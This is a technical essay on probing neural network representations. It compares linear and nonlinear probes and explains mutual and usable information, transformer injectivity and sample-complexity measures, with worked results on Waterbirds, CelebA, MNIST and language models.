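Suppose that half of the molecules have no oxygen atoms, a quarter have one and a quarter have two, and that one activation has residuals of 1, −4 and 2, respectively. The residual has zero correlation with the number of oxygen atoms, so a linear probe finds nothing. But the three values are all different, so a decision tree can still recover the number exactly with two thresholds.

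Steier describes the trees' scores as inflated and recommends linear probes for this kind of experiment. This makes sense for his purpose, because composition alone predicts 39% of the variance in one of his main targets, an energy gap between electron orbitals. Boosted trees could score well on that target by reconstructing the composition, without any information about geometry. But the trees correctly detected that composition was still present in the residuals, and the linear probe missed it. The regression practically guaranteed the linear probe's score of zero, since average atomic mass is a weighted sum of the shares that Steier had removed.

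LEACE has the same limitation, so *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) separately measures how much a nonlinear probe can recover after a linear deletion.

A better control is to compare examples in which the unwanted property cannot vary. Steier also did this, with pairs of molecules that have the same formula but different structures. A linear classifier correctly picked the molecule with the larger energy gap 94.6% of the time using the residuals of his best network, and 52.5% of the time, close to chance, using the part of the activations predicted from composition. Nonlinear probes would be safer to use on such pairs, because they could not use composition to distinguish the two molecules.

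### Choosing probes by affine invariance

Most experimenters choose the size of a nonlinear probe by habit or by trial and error. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, derive a family of probes from a symmetry of neural networks. Suppose that two networks with linear heads give identical output scores for every input. Lee and Kondor prove that, under fairly mild conditions, their last-layer representations differ only by an affine map:

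h′ = Ah + b

where A is an invertible matrix and b is a fixed vector. The two networks behave identically, so the choice between h and h′ is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. A family of probes should not find a feature in one and miss it in the other. For this, every probe on h needs a counterpart in the family that gives the same scores on h′.

They also require the family to be simple, meaning that every probe in it is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite set of functions. Only polynomials up to some maximum degree meet both requirements. Linear probes have degree 1. Quadratic probes have degree 2 and can also use products of two activations, such as m × t.

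In a simulation that hid two bits in 64 activations, linear probes were 50.1% accurate at detecting whether the bits matched, and quadratic probes were 100% accurate. Lee and Kondor also built a set of tasks that require probes of different polynomial degrees, from 2 to 8. Probes one degree too low did no better than guessing, while probes of the right degree scored at least 98.5%. The lowest degree that works could therefore measure how indirectly a network encodes a feature.

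A practical difficulty is the number of weights. A full quadratic probe on the 2,048 activations of a ResNet-50 has about 2.1 million weights for each output, and a balanced Waterbirds set has at most 532 images. Lee and Kondor's answer is to allow only a few products of weighted sums. With one product, the probe is

f(h) = α(u·h + p)(w·h + q) + linear terms

One experiment tested this on whether a subject and verb agree in number, using 60 scores from linear probes on the two words. On the largest of three language models, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.755, the full quadratic probe 0.872, and the single-product probe 0.955. The full quadratic probe fitted its training data almost perfectly, so it probably did worse than the single-product probe because it overfitted.

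The theorem alone does not rule out MLP probes. An MLP with ten hidden units also has an exact counterpart after any affine change, because its first layer can absorb the change. It fails the simplicity requirement that probes be weighted sums of a fixed set of functions, because adding two such MLPs can require twenty hidden units. But the single-product probes that did best in the experiment also fail this requirement, because adding two of them can require two products. The symmetry is a good reason to distrust probes that depend on the coordinates, including last-layer retraining with an L1 penalty, which favours solutions that use few of the original activations. It is a weaker reason to prefer polynomials to small MLPs. Lee and Kondor prove the symmetry only for the last layer, and they acknowledge that earlier layers may have different symmetries.

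### Reading the gap between linear and nonlinear scores

A nonlinear probe may outperform a linear one because the network encodes the feature nonlinearly, or because the probe itself computes the feature from information that was already in the input. To tell these apart, one can run both probes on something that contains the same raw information without the network's learned processing, such as the input itself or an untrained copy of the network.

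*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) applies linear and MLP probes to CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. The probes looked for spatial relations, such as one object being left of another, in the vector that CLIP computes for a caption. At an early layer, an MLP probe scored up to 0.214 on the paper's scale. But the same MLP scored 0.218 when given only a list of the words in the caption, so its score at that layer is no evidence that CLIP had computed the relation. At the last layer, replacing the linear probe with an MLP raised the score only from 0.066 to 0.086. The paper concludes that CLIP lost the relation rather than storing it in a nonlinear code.

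The word lists also produced the opposite result, with a linear probe scoring 0.359 and the MLP 0.218. The MLP could in principle have represented a similar rule, so the difference must come from training it on limited data. A nonlinear probe's failure to beat a linear one is therefore only weak evidence that no nonlinear code exists.

When an MLP probe outperforms a linear method, this shows nonlinear encoding only if a trained linear probe fails as well. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) defines a "probe gap" for language models as the accuracy of an MLP minus a linear accuracy, and takes a large gap as a sign of nonlinear encoding. The linear accuracy comes from applying the model's own output layer to an earlier layer. This method misses concepts that the earlier layer encodes linearly but in different directions from those the output layer uses, while a trained linear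 probe would find them.

The head is linear, so neither the original head nor a retrained one can use information in the layer just before it that only a nonlinear probe can find. If the information is in an earlier layer, the rest of the network may still convert it into a form that the head can use.

On Waterbirds, the networks that Kirichenko and colleagues trained from random weights leave the most room for a nonlinear probe to outperform a linear one, since a new linear head reached only 53.9% on the worst group. Suppose an MLP probe reached 70% on the same representation. If it also reached 70% on an untrained copy of the network, the probe could have learned to recognise the birds from the image information that random weights preserve. If an equally well-tuned probe reached only 55% on the untrained copy, training would have made the birds easier to recognise, in a form that a linear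 head cannot use.

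## Mutual information and usable information

How well a probe reads a feature depends on how complex the experimenter allows the probe to be. Mutual information measures everything that any observer could work out from the representation, however complex the computation, while usable information measures only what a stated family of predictors can extract. The two measures often lead to different conclusions about whether a network has the core feature.

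### Entropy and mutual information

Let C be the core feature, equal to 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird, and let p be the share of waterbirds. The entropy of C is

H(C) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is the average uncertainty about the bird's type, in bits, before anyone looks at the image. It is 1 bit when the two types are equally common and 0.78 bits in the Waterbirds training set, where 23% of the birds are waterbirds.

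Let R be the representation, and let H(C|R) be the average uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows R. Mutual information is the difference:

I(C;R) = H(C) − H(C|R)

If the two types of bird are equally common, the mutual information between R and the bird's type is 1 bit when R always determines the type and 0 when R is unrelated to it.

The value depends on the data as well as on the network. A representation that contained only the background would have 0.54 of the 0.78 bits of information about the bird on the Waterbirds training set, but none on a balanced set.

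### Why no layer can gain information

A network computes R from the input X, so anyone who knows X can also compute R. Learning R then adds nothing, which means that H(C|X) = H(C|X,R). Extra knowledge can't raise average uncertainty, so H(C|X,R) ≤ H(C|R). Putting these together gives

I(C;R) ≤ I(C;X)

The data-processing inequality implies that no layer of a network can hold more information about the bird in a photograph than the photograph does, or more than the layer before it.

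If the network is injective, meaning that it maps distinct inputs to distinct vectors, an observer with unlimited computing power can recover X from R. The two sides are then equal, so the representation holds exactly as much information about the bird as the photograph does, whatever the network has learned.

We can learn little about a representation from this, as an extreme case shows. Suppose every photograph has its own random serial number. The serial number has the full 1 bit of information about the bird, because an observer who knows which photograph has which number can look up the answer. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) make the same point about language in *Conditional probing*: giving every sentence its own number preserves as much information about grammar as BERT's vectors do.

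Pimentel and colleagues used this argument to question probing, because it implies that a perfect probe's score would be a fact about the language rather than about BERT. They assumed that BERT's vectors are all different, since there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, and an exact coincidence should therefore have probability zero.

### Language models almost never merge two inputs

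*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) studies decoder-only transformers, which read text from left to right. It proves that, with probability one, any two different prompts give different vectors at the last position of the last layer. The theorem assumes smooth (analytic) activation functions, a finite vocabulary and prompt length, initial weights drawn from a distribution with a density, and a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

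The proof runs as follows:

1. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their vectors is an analytic function of the network's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw of weights has no chance of landing in it.
2. At least one choice of weights separates the two prompts, so the distance is not zero everywhere.
3. A gradient-descent step can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it can't squeeze a region with volume into a set without any. Training therefore doesn't create collisions either.

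There are finitely many prompts, so the result holds for all pairs at once. The theorem does not apply to BERT because BERT is bidirectional.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in existing models, comparing about 5 billion pairs from 100,000 prompts, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair at the last layer was 0.62 apart, while their threshold for a collision was 0.000001. They then took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest to one another and added every possible next token to each. They compared more than 343 billion pairs per model and again found none.

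Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extended the result to every layer and tested Llama-3 and Qwen models. It found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but it found some at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. The proof also doesn't cover low-precision training or gradient clipping, both of which are common.

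A prompt that can be recovered in principle may still take a lot of computation to recover. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm recovered all of 100 twenty-token prompts from GPT-2, in 28 seconds on average. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used a different search on ten-token prompts. It recovered 66.9% exactly, and 97.5% with a longer and wider search that took about 27 seconds per token. Both methods need the model's weights and its vectors at every position. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem is about the last vector, but they leave efficient recovery from that vector alone to future work.

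They conclude that a probe's failure on such a model is not due to missing information. That is correct for mutual information, but the theorem also applies to a model with random weights. If a core feature is in the text, its mutual information with the last vector is the same before training, after training, and after training on data with a shortcut. Nearly every feature would count as present in nearly every such model, so mutual information can't be used to detect learning or suppression.

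### Image networks with pooling

The theorem doesn't carry over to a ResNet-50, and Nikolaou and colleagues list even vision transformers as an open problem. A standard input photograph has 150,528 numbers and the representation has 2,048. No continuous function can map that many freely varying numbers to so few without giving some different inputs the same output. Individual layers can lose information too. ReLU, the usual activation function in these networks, replaces every negative number with zero. *Injectivity of ReLU layers* (Haider, Ehler and Balazs, 2024) shows that whether a ReLU layer is injective depends on its weights, its biases and the range of the data. *i-RevNet* (2018) lists max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch, among the operations that aren't invertible in general.

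These losses are sometimes smaller than they look. In *Signal Recovery from Pooling Representations*, Bruna (2013) derived conditions under which pooling after a ReLU is invertible, and reconstructed handwritten digits and image patches from pooled values.

A collision also matters for the core feature only if one input shows a waterbird and the other a landbird. If moving a gull slightly to the left leaves every average unchanged, the network has lost the gull's position but nothing about its type. A waterbird and a landbird could share all 2,048 averages in a network whose units are mostly stuck at zero, but this seems unlikely among a few thousand photographs in a working network.

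In image networks, mutual information is not guaranteed to stay at its maximum, but it probably stays close on data sets like Waterbirds. Chew and Wang's finding that averaging mixes digits with objects is compatible with this, because mixing can make two features very hard to separate while still leaving a different vector for every picture.

### What a probe's loss can prove

Nobody knows the true probability of a waterbird given each vector, so experimenters estimate mutual information with a probe. Let q(C|R) be the probability the probe assigns to the correct type. Its average loss is

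E[−log₂ q(C|R)] = H(C|R) + estimation error

The estimation error is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. Subtracting the loss from H(C) therefore gives a lower bound on mutual information:

I(C;R) ≥ H(C) − loss

Suppose that birds of both types are equally common and that a probe is right 90% of the time, always with 90% confidence. Its loss is 0.47 bits, so the representation contains at least 0.53 bits of information about the bird's type. A probe that always gives each type a 50% probability has a loss of 1 bit, which gives a lower bound of zero. The true value could then be anywhere from 0 to 1 bit, so a failed probe never proves that the information is absent.

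Accuracy alone also gives a lower bound on mutual information. If the groups are equal in size, the 92.9% worst-group accuracy that Kirichenko and colleagues measured on Waterbirds implies at least 0.63 bits, and the 53.9% they measured for a network trained from random weights implies at least 0.004 bits. But both representations contain the full bit if no waterbird has the same vector as a landbird.

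Estimates can rank representations in an order that the theory rules out. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. If BERT's vectors are unique, they must have at least as much information about part of speech as fastText's. The estimate for BERT was 0.16 bits higher in English but 0.13 bits lower in Turkish, and it was higher in only five of eleven languages. The probes had too few examples to extract all the information in BERT's vectors.

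### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the unlimited observer with a family V of allowed predictors. Each predictor f takes a representation and returns a probability for each value of C. The uncertainty that remains is the loss of the best predictor in the family:

H_V(C|R) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[R](C)]

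(Strictly, this is the lowest value that the family can approach.) H_V(C) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no input. Usable information, also called V-information, is the difference:

I_V(R → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C|R)

Xu and colleagues require V, the family of allowed predictors, to include predictors that ignore the input and return a constant guess. This keeps usable information from being negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

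Computation can create usable information for a restricted family of predictors. Their example is encryption. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with its topic as the plain text does, but a program that classifies English text can use only the plain text. The same effect occurs with the Othello discs, which are black when m × t = 1. Suppose the four combinations of m and t are equally common. A linear predictor with access to m and t can do no better than predict a 50% chance of black every time, so the linearly usable information is 0 bits. If the next layer computes m × t, the linearly usable information rises to 1 bit, although the mutual information is 1 bit at both layers.

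With linear predictors, the measure expresses a linear probe's performance in bits. The experimenter fits a logistic regression, measures its loss on new examples, and subtracts that loss from H(C). The result adds no evidence beyond the probe's accuracy, but it does account for confidence. A probe that is right 90% of the time with 99.9% confidence in every answer has a loss of 0.998 bits, so by this measure it has extracted almost no information.

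Xu and colleagues argue that usable information can be estimated more reliably than mutual information, and they prove an upper bound on the estimation error when the same N examples are used to fit and evaluate the predictor. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for typical families of predictors, but it is loose for a balanced Waterbirds set of 532 images. At 90% confidence, with predicted probabilities never below 5%, it allows an error of 0.92 bits even before adding a term for the complexity of the family. Separate test images give a much more precise estimate of the fitted probe's loss, though the best probe in the family may still do better.

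Unlike mutual information in an injective network, usable information can fall during training. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2020) reports that networks encode meaningful but irrelevant information early in training and discard it later. Networks trained with a shortcut might also encode a core feature and then discard it once the shortcut makes it unnecessary, although the paper's experiments did not test this.

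### Conditional probing

Hewitt and colleagues extended usable information to ask what a representation adds to some baseline B:

I_V(R → C | B) = H_V(C|B) − H_V(C|B,R)

The experimenter trains one probe on B alone and another on B and R together, then subtracts the second loss from the first. The more common method, which compares a probe trained on B with one trained on R, penalises R for lacking information that B already supplies. For example, a representation that encoded part of speech only for ambiguous words would score worse than a dictionary, even though it supplies the information the dictionary lacks.

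They applied both methods to ELMo, with its context-free word vectors as the baseline. Values are in bits:

| Property | Separate probes, layer 1 | Separate probes, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For part of speech, half of the apparent loss between layers disappeared. The second layer had mostly lost information that the word vectors already supplied. A conditional value can't truly be lower than the difference between separate probes, but in the sentiment row it came out 0.01 bits lower at layer 1, which gives a sense of the estimation error.

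One can measure what training taught a network about birds by using an untrained copy's representation as the baseline and estimating how much information the trained representation adds. The true amount is never negative, so this can't reveal suppression. Detecting suppression requires estimating what the untrained copy adds to the trained one. With a ResNet-50, a probe on both representations has 4,096 activations as input, which is a lot for 532 images.

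The baseline can also be the spurious feature. In the skewed Waterbirds training set, the background leaves 0.24 bits of uncertainty about the bird, so a representation can add at most that much information. Conditioning on the background removes the part of an ordinary probe's score that comes from the background.

Giving a probe the background label can also make a representation look more useful than it is. Suppose that the bird type c and the background s are independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that the only activation is c + s. A sum of 2 or −2 determines the bird type, but when the sum is 0, which happens half the time, both types are equally likely. The representation therefore has 0.5 bits of information about the bird type, though a probe that also receives s can subtract it and recover the full bit. A classifier in use has no background label to subtract, so an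 engineer should use the 0.5-bit figure.

A drop in any of these measures may also come from the data. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, scores a probe by where it falls between a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg trained transformers to combine the results of simulated studies, then tested them on data where random error played a larger part. The conditional gain for one key quantity, measured as R² instead of bits, fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The distance from floor to ceiling also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the representation still supplied about 95% of what was available beyond the floor. When a bird probe does worse on blurred photographs, its gain likewise needs to be compared with the distance from floor to ceiling. If the estimated ceiling is too low, though,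 the share supplied by the representation will look too high.

### Information from a limited number of examples

Usable information assumes that someone has found the best predictor in the family, however many examples that takes. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, put the examples into the definition. A predictor starts with prior beliefs about how representations relate to labels, and updates them on a set d of N labelled examples. Bayesian mutual information is

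I(R → C | d) = H(C | d) − H(C | R, d)

where both terms are now the average losses of this predictor on new data, first without and then with access to the representation.

With no examples, the value is zero if the predictor's prior is that the representation is uninformative. With few examples, the value can be negative, because the predictor may learn false patterns and do worse than one that ignores the representation. With unlimited examples, the value approaches mutual information if the predictor can represent the true relation, and usable information if it can't.

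Pimentel and Cotterell measured Bayesian mutual information at 50 sample sizes for each of four languages, using neural-network probes. They approximated the Bayesian update by fitting a single best set of weights. For grammatical relations in English, BERT and two similar models gave negative values when examples were scarce, while the simpler fastText vectors gave positive ones. Random word vectors slowly approached fastText as the data grew, as expected if both identify the word and differ mainly in how easy they are to use. Two representations with equal mutual information can therefore have very different Bayesian mutual information at 100 examples. Description length also depends on the number of examples, but it keeps growing with more data, while Bayesian mutual information levels off.

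### Does the choice of family decide the verdict?

An obvious objection to usable information is that its value depends on V, which the experimenter picks. Xu and colleagues' own results show that this matters in practice. They trained representations to hide a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from one family of neural networks. On three data sets, the attribute was usually well hidden from that family, but other families could still extract it.

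If linear predictors can extract 0.6 bits, any larger family that includes them can extract at least as much, given enough data. But a larger family may find information where linear predictors found none, and it may change which of two networks ranks higher. Suppose one network has an activation that matches the bird 90% of the time, and another encodes the bird perfectly as a product of two activations. Linear predictors extract 0.53 bits from the first network and none from the second. Predictors that can also multiply activations still extract 0.53 bits from the first, but they extract a full bit from the second.

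Hewitt and colleagues treat the family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property, and advise choosing it for reasons outside the probing experiment. An engineer who plans to fit a new linear head has a good reason to choose a linear family, because it matches what the head can do. A researcher who wants to know whether the network "has" the bird in some broader sense has no equally good reason to choose a particular family.

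Lee and Kondor's symmetry argument narrows the choice to polynomials but doesn't determine their degree. It also doesn't apply to every network, because their proof that two networks with identical outputs have equivalent last layers requires a head with at least as many outputs as there are activations. Language models usually meet this condition, since they have an output for every token in the vocabulary. A Waterbirds head has two outputs for 2,048 activations, so two classifiers could agree on every image and still differ in how much usable information they have about the bird.

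Usable information is not evidence that a network uses that information, whichever family is chosen. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives an example of two systems with the same 1 bit of usable information, where one makes no errors and the other is wrong half the time.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, accept the dependence on V and use it to compare networks. They call two representations functionally similar for a task if, given either one, the other adds no usable information about the answer. They test this by stitching, which means training a small map from one network's representation to the other's and measuring how much accuracy the second network's remaining layers retain when given the mapped representation. They then repeat the test in the opposite direction.

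Across 58 image networks and 12,459 pairs of layers, the two directions often gave different results, so success in one direction doesn't establish similarity. The study also measured how well one representation could reconstruct another. More flexible maps raised this score for every pair, as the theory predicts. Pairs that reconstructed each other well almost always supported the same predictions, but so did many pairs that reconstructed each other poorly. A low overall similarity between a network trained with a shortcut and one trained without it is therefore weak evidence that they differ on the core feature.

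Their definition could be used to check whether Izmailov and colleagues' ordinarily trained and Group DRO networks, which scored about the same with new heads, have the same information about the birds. One could fit a linear probe to both representations together and compare its loss with that of a probe fitted to each alone. If the combined probe did clearly better than both single probes, each representation would have linearly usable information about birds that the other lacked. If it did no better, the two might have the same information, or there might be too few balanced images to fit a probe to twice as many activations.

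## The number of balanced examples needed

If a network already represents the core feature, a probe should need only a few balanced examples to read it out. If the feature is missing, the probe has to learn it from the examples, such as what a waterbird looks like, which should take many more. So one can measure how many balanced examples a probe needs to do well, instead of how well it does with one balanced set.

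### The loss-data curve

*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) uses the loss-data curve, which plots a probe's loss on new examples against the number of training examples. To draw the curve, an experimenter trains the same kind of probe on several random training sets of each size and averages the losses at each size. Let L(n) be the average loss after training on n examples.

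Several other measures are properties of this curve. An ordinary probe's loss is the curve's height at one value of n. Mutual information depends on the height the curve approaches as n grows, if the probe is flexible enough. Usable information depends on this height for a restricted family of probes. Description length is the area under the curve up to some n.

Two curves can cross, so the better representation at one value of n may be the worse one at another. Whitney and colleagues therefore fix the loss instead of the number of examples. They choose a tolerance ε, the highest loss that counts as success, and define the *ε sample complexity* as the smallest number of examples that achieves it:

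n(ε) = min { n : L(n) ≤ ε }

Their second measure, *surplus description length* (SDL), adds up how far the loss exceeds the tolerance along the way:

SDL(ε) = Σₙ max(0, L(n) − ε)

The sum runs over all n from 1 upwards. SDL is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at height ε.

Two probes can have the same sample complexity but different SDLs. Suppose ε is 0.2 bits and both probes reach it at 100 examples. At every smaller size, the first has a loss of 0.3 bits and the second has a loss of 1 bit. Both have a sample complexity of 100, but the SDL is 9.9 bits for the first and 79.2 bits for the second, because the first probe's loss was already close to ε at the smaller sizes.

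### Sixty digits or thirty thousand

Whitney and colleagues compared three representations of the handwritten digits in MNIST. One was the last hidden layer of a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. Another was the raw pixels. The third was the eight-number code of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress the digits and reconstruct them. The probes had two hidden layers of 512 units, and ε was 0.1. Losses and SDL are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), and guessing among ten digits costs 2.3 nats:

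| | CIFAR-10 network | Raw pixels | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with 60 examples | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| Loss with 31,936 examples | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Examples needed for a loss of 0.1 | 3,395 | 31,936 | over 31,936 |
| SDL | 261 | 1,837 | over 1,705 |

The autoencoder looked best with 60 examples and worst with 31,936. An experimenter who compared losses with only 60 examples would have picked the wrong representation for any task that needs accurate predictions.

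A measure with a fixed target avoids this mistake because it can return "not enough data", whereas comparing losses at a fixed n always produces a ranking, even when every probe is bad. With 60 examples, no representation had reached a loss of 0.1, so the sample complexity of all three was over 60. The SDL was also only a lower bound, since the area it measures was still growing.

The counts are approximate because Whitney and colleagues measured the curve at 20 dataset sizes, each about 1.57 times the one before, and reported the first size that met the target. The curve for the CIFAR-10 network therefore crossed 0.1 somewhere between about 2,170 and 3,395 examples, and the curve for the pixels between about 20,400 and 31,936. Compared with the pixels, the network reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of between 6 and 15.

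That network's training data contained no digits. A low count therefore shows that a feature is easy to learn from a representation, but not that the network's training was about that feature. Some of the reduction in examples needed may come from the convolutional architecture, which one could check by repeating the test on an untrained copy of the network.

The ranking also changed in a larger part-of-speech experiment on the layers of the language model ELMo. ELMo's context-free word vectors gave a lower loss than its second contextual layer with 461 examples (0.75 against 0.87), but a higher loss with 474,838 (0.17 against 0.09). The first contextual layer reached the target loss of 0.1 with 237,967 examples and the second with 474,838, while the word vectors never reached it.

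### Applying the count to a core feature

On Waterbirds, one could measure the curve in five steps:

1. Freeze the network and record its representation of the validation images.
2. Draw balanced sets of increasing size, for example with 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 133 images per group, and make several draws at each size.
3. Fit a linear head to each set, choosing the penalty separately for each size.
4. Average the worst-group accuracy at each size, and find the smallest size that reaches a target such as 90%.
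5. Repeat all this on the same network before it trained on Waterbirds.

Accuracy can replace loss, because Whitney and colleagues allow any measure of success that improves steadily with more data. The 92.9% accuracy that Kirichenko and colleagues reported for Waterbirds, using about 500 images, is then one point on a curve of accuracy against dataset size.

The curve stops at 532 images because the validation set has no more. If the head has not reached the target by then, the result is "over 532". This is consistent with a missing feature, but also with a weakly represented one that the head could have used to reach the target with 2,000 images.

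The target has to be reachable. Some Waterbirds images are mislabelled, so a target of 100% accuracy would make the number of examples needed infinite for every representation. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw inputs and using its loss as the target. On Waterbirds, which has only 4,795 training images and a strong shortcut, that target would be very easy to reach, so it is probably better to take the target from a network trained without the shortcut.

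### Could the balanced examples have taught the feature?

A few hundred balanced images might contain enough information to teach the core feature by themselves. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues used the balanced validation images to retrain different amounts of the network from scratch, leaving the earlier layers as they were. In a separate experiment, they took a network with ImageNet weights that had never seen the Waterbirds or CelebA training sets, and trained all of it on the balanced images. These are the worst-group accuracies, in percent:

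| Layers trained on the balanced images | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1 | 88.3 |
| Last two layers | 93.1 | 87.2 |
| Last block | 90.7 | 83.0 |
| All layers, from random weights | 35.6 | 77.8 |
| All layers, from ImageNet weights | 89.3 | 84.4 |

On Waterbirds, a network with random weights learned nothing useful about the worst group from the balanced images alone, so the 93.1% must have depended on what was already in the frozen layers.

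The smallest validation group in CelebA has 182 images, so a balanced set of its four groups has at most 728. A network with random weights learned hair colour from those faces and scored 77.8% on the worst group. That is 27.8 points above guessing, while the retrained last layer scored 38.3 points above. Hair colour is evidently easy to learn from a few hundred faces, so a high probe score on CelebA is weaker evidence that the network had already learned it.

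Training from random weights is also a lenient test, because a ResNet-50 has more than 20 million weights to fit and would fail to learn many features that a simpler learner could learn from 532 images. The last row of the table shows a stricter test, which starts from ImageNet weights and trains on only the balanced images. This reached 89.3% on Waterbirds, so the 4,795 skewed training images added less than 4 points. The skewed images in CelebA added about the same.

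On CelebA, a new head on frozen ImageNet features scored 73.1%, and training all the layers on the same kind of balanced set raised this to 84.4%. The network can therefore learn enough about hair colour from the balanced faces to add about 11 points. Freezing the features prevents this, so the number of balanced examples needed is better evidence of what a network had already learned when only a linear head is trained than when the whole network is retrained.

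### Why a few balanced examples can go a long way

Kirichenko and colleagues measured how accuracy changed with the number of balanced images on ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes. The balanced images were *Mixed-Rand* images, which combine each object with a random background. The researchers fitted new heads on a frozen ResNet-50 to different numbers of these images, up to 45,000.

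A head fitted only to ordinary photographs already scored 86% on mixed pictures and 92% on objects against black, which left little room for improvement. Fitting it to mixed pictures as well raised both scores, along with accuracy on objects pasted onto paintings. When the experimenters changed only the background, the prediction stayed the same 92.4% of the time, up from 87.5%. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, the gain was small even with all 45,000 pictures, because the background isn't the main difficulty there.

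The curve for ImageNet-9 thus mostly measures how many pictures it takes to stop a head from relying on the background, which can differ from the number it takes to find the object in the representation.

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) suggest why the first problem takes so few balanced examples. They trained networks on strings of +1s and −1s in which a simple spurious function matched a more complex core function with probability λ. They report that retraining the last layer helped most when it used only a small amount of balanced data. But the experiment varied λ in the retraining data, so it tested how balanced the examples were more than how many there were.

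Their theory gives a reason for the diminishing returns. If the network has not yet learned the core feature, the best weight for the spurious one is

log(λ / (1 − λ))

If 950 of 1,000 images match the shortcut and 50 do not, the best weight on the shortcut is log(950/50), or 2.94. Adding 50 more images that do not match lowers the weight by 0.69, and adding another 50 lowers it by only 0.41. The first few counterexamples therefore reduce reliance on the shortcut the most.

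The networks also tended to use separate hidden units for the two features, which makes the repair easier. In one task, the head's average weight on core units was 1.6 times its average weight on spurious units. After retraining on balanced data, the ratio was 57. A head can shift its weight to the core units with few examples if the network already separates the features, but not all networks do. Chew and Wang's networks, for example, mixed digits with objects before the last layer.

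Qiu and colleagues also note that the core feature is often highly decodable from pretrained networks before they train on the skewed data. If such a network needs few balanced examples, that may mostly reflect its pretraining.

### Faint features

A network may represent a core feature so weakly that the head has to amplify it. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, trace this to noise. Core noise is randomness in the link between core feature and label, such as mislabelled birds. Spurious noise is randomness in the link between label and spurious feature, such as the 5% of birds on the opposite background. For a simplified linear network, they show that the lowest training loss comes from giving the core feature a share

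α = η²_spu / (η²_core + η²_spu)

of the weight and the spurious feature the rest. Here η²_core and η²_spu are the variances of the two kinds of noise.

If the core noise and the spurious noise have equal variance, the core feature gets half the weight. If the core noise has four times the variance of the spurious noise, the core feature gets a fifth. A new head could multiply the output by five to restore the core feature's full weight, but the prediction would then contain four times the spurious noise.

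When core noise is smaller than spurious noise, the new head's error is provably at most 1 + η²_core/η²_spu times the lowest possible error, which is less than double. When core noise is much larger, the error can be many times the lowest possible. Both theorems assume unlimited examples for the new head, so collecting more balanced data would not help.

To test this, they flipped some of the labels in Waterbirds, in both the training images and the images for the new head, but not in the test images. They compared ordinary training with a new head on ImageNet features alone, and with their own method, which freezes some of the pretrained features and trains the rest. These are the worst-group accuracies with a new head, in percent:

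| Labels flipped | Ordinary training | ImageNet features | Freeze then Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0 | 93.2 | 94.5 |
| 4% | 92.8 | 92.6 | 92.9 |
| 6% | 90.8 | 93.0 | 92.8 |
| 10% | 87.6 | 93.1 | 92.4 |

Ordinary training improved on ImageNet features when label noise was 4% or less and did worse when it was 6% or more. That fits the theory well, since the spurious noise was 5%. Wrong labels in the probing set can't explain the decline, because the heads on ImageNet features were fitted to equally noisy labels and barely got worse. So training on the noisier labels suppressed the core feature, making the bird harder to read from the network's features than before.

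Ye and colleagues did not vary the number of probing examples, but a faint core feature can require more of them even when it is still separable from the spurious one. In the earlier example of a bird signal a times as strong as the background, a head with an L1 penalty uses no activations until the number of balanced images, n, exceeds 2 / (C · a), where a smaller C means a stronger penalty. With C = 0.1, the head needs more than 200 balanced images to use a bird signal a tenth as strong as the background, and more than 2,000 to use one a hundredth as strong. With only 532 images, the head would be guessing in the second case, although the bird is perfectly decodable.

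How long a network trains can also affect how faint the core feature is. Qiu and colleagues show that once a network has learned the spurious feature, the gradient that teaches it the core feature is multiplied by 4λ(1 − λ). With a 95% match (λ = 0.95), this factor is 0.19, so the core feature grows at about a fifth of its normal speed. Two networks could therefore need different numbers of balanced examples only because one trained for longer.

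### Penalties, dimensions and small groups

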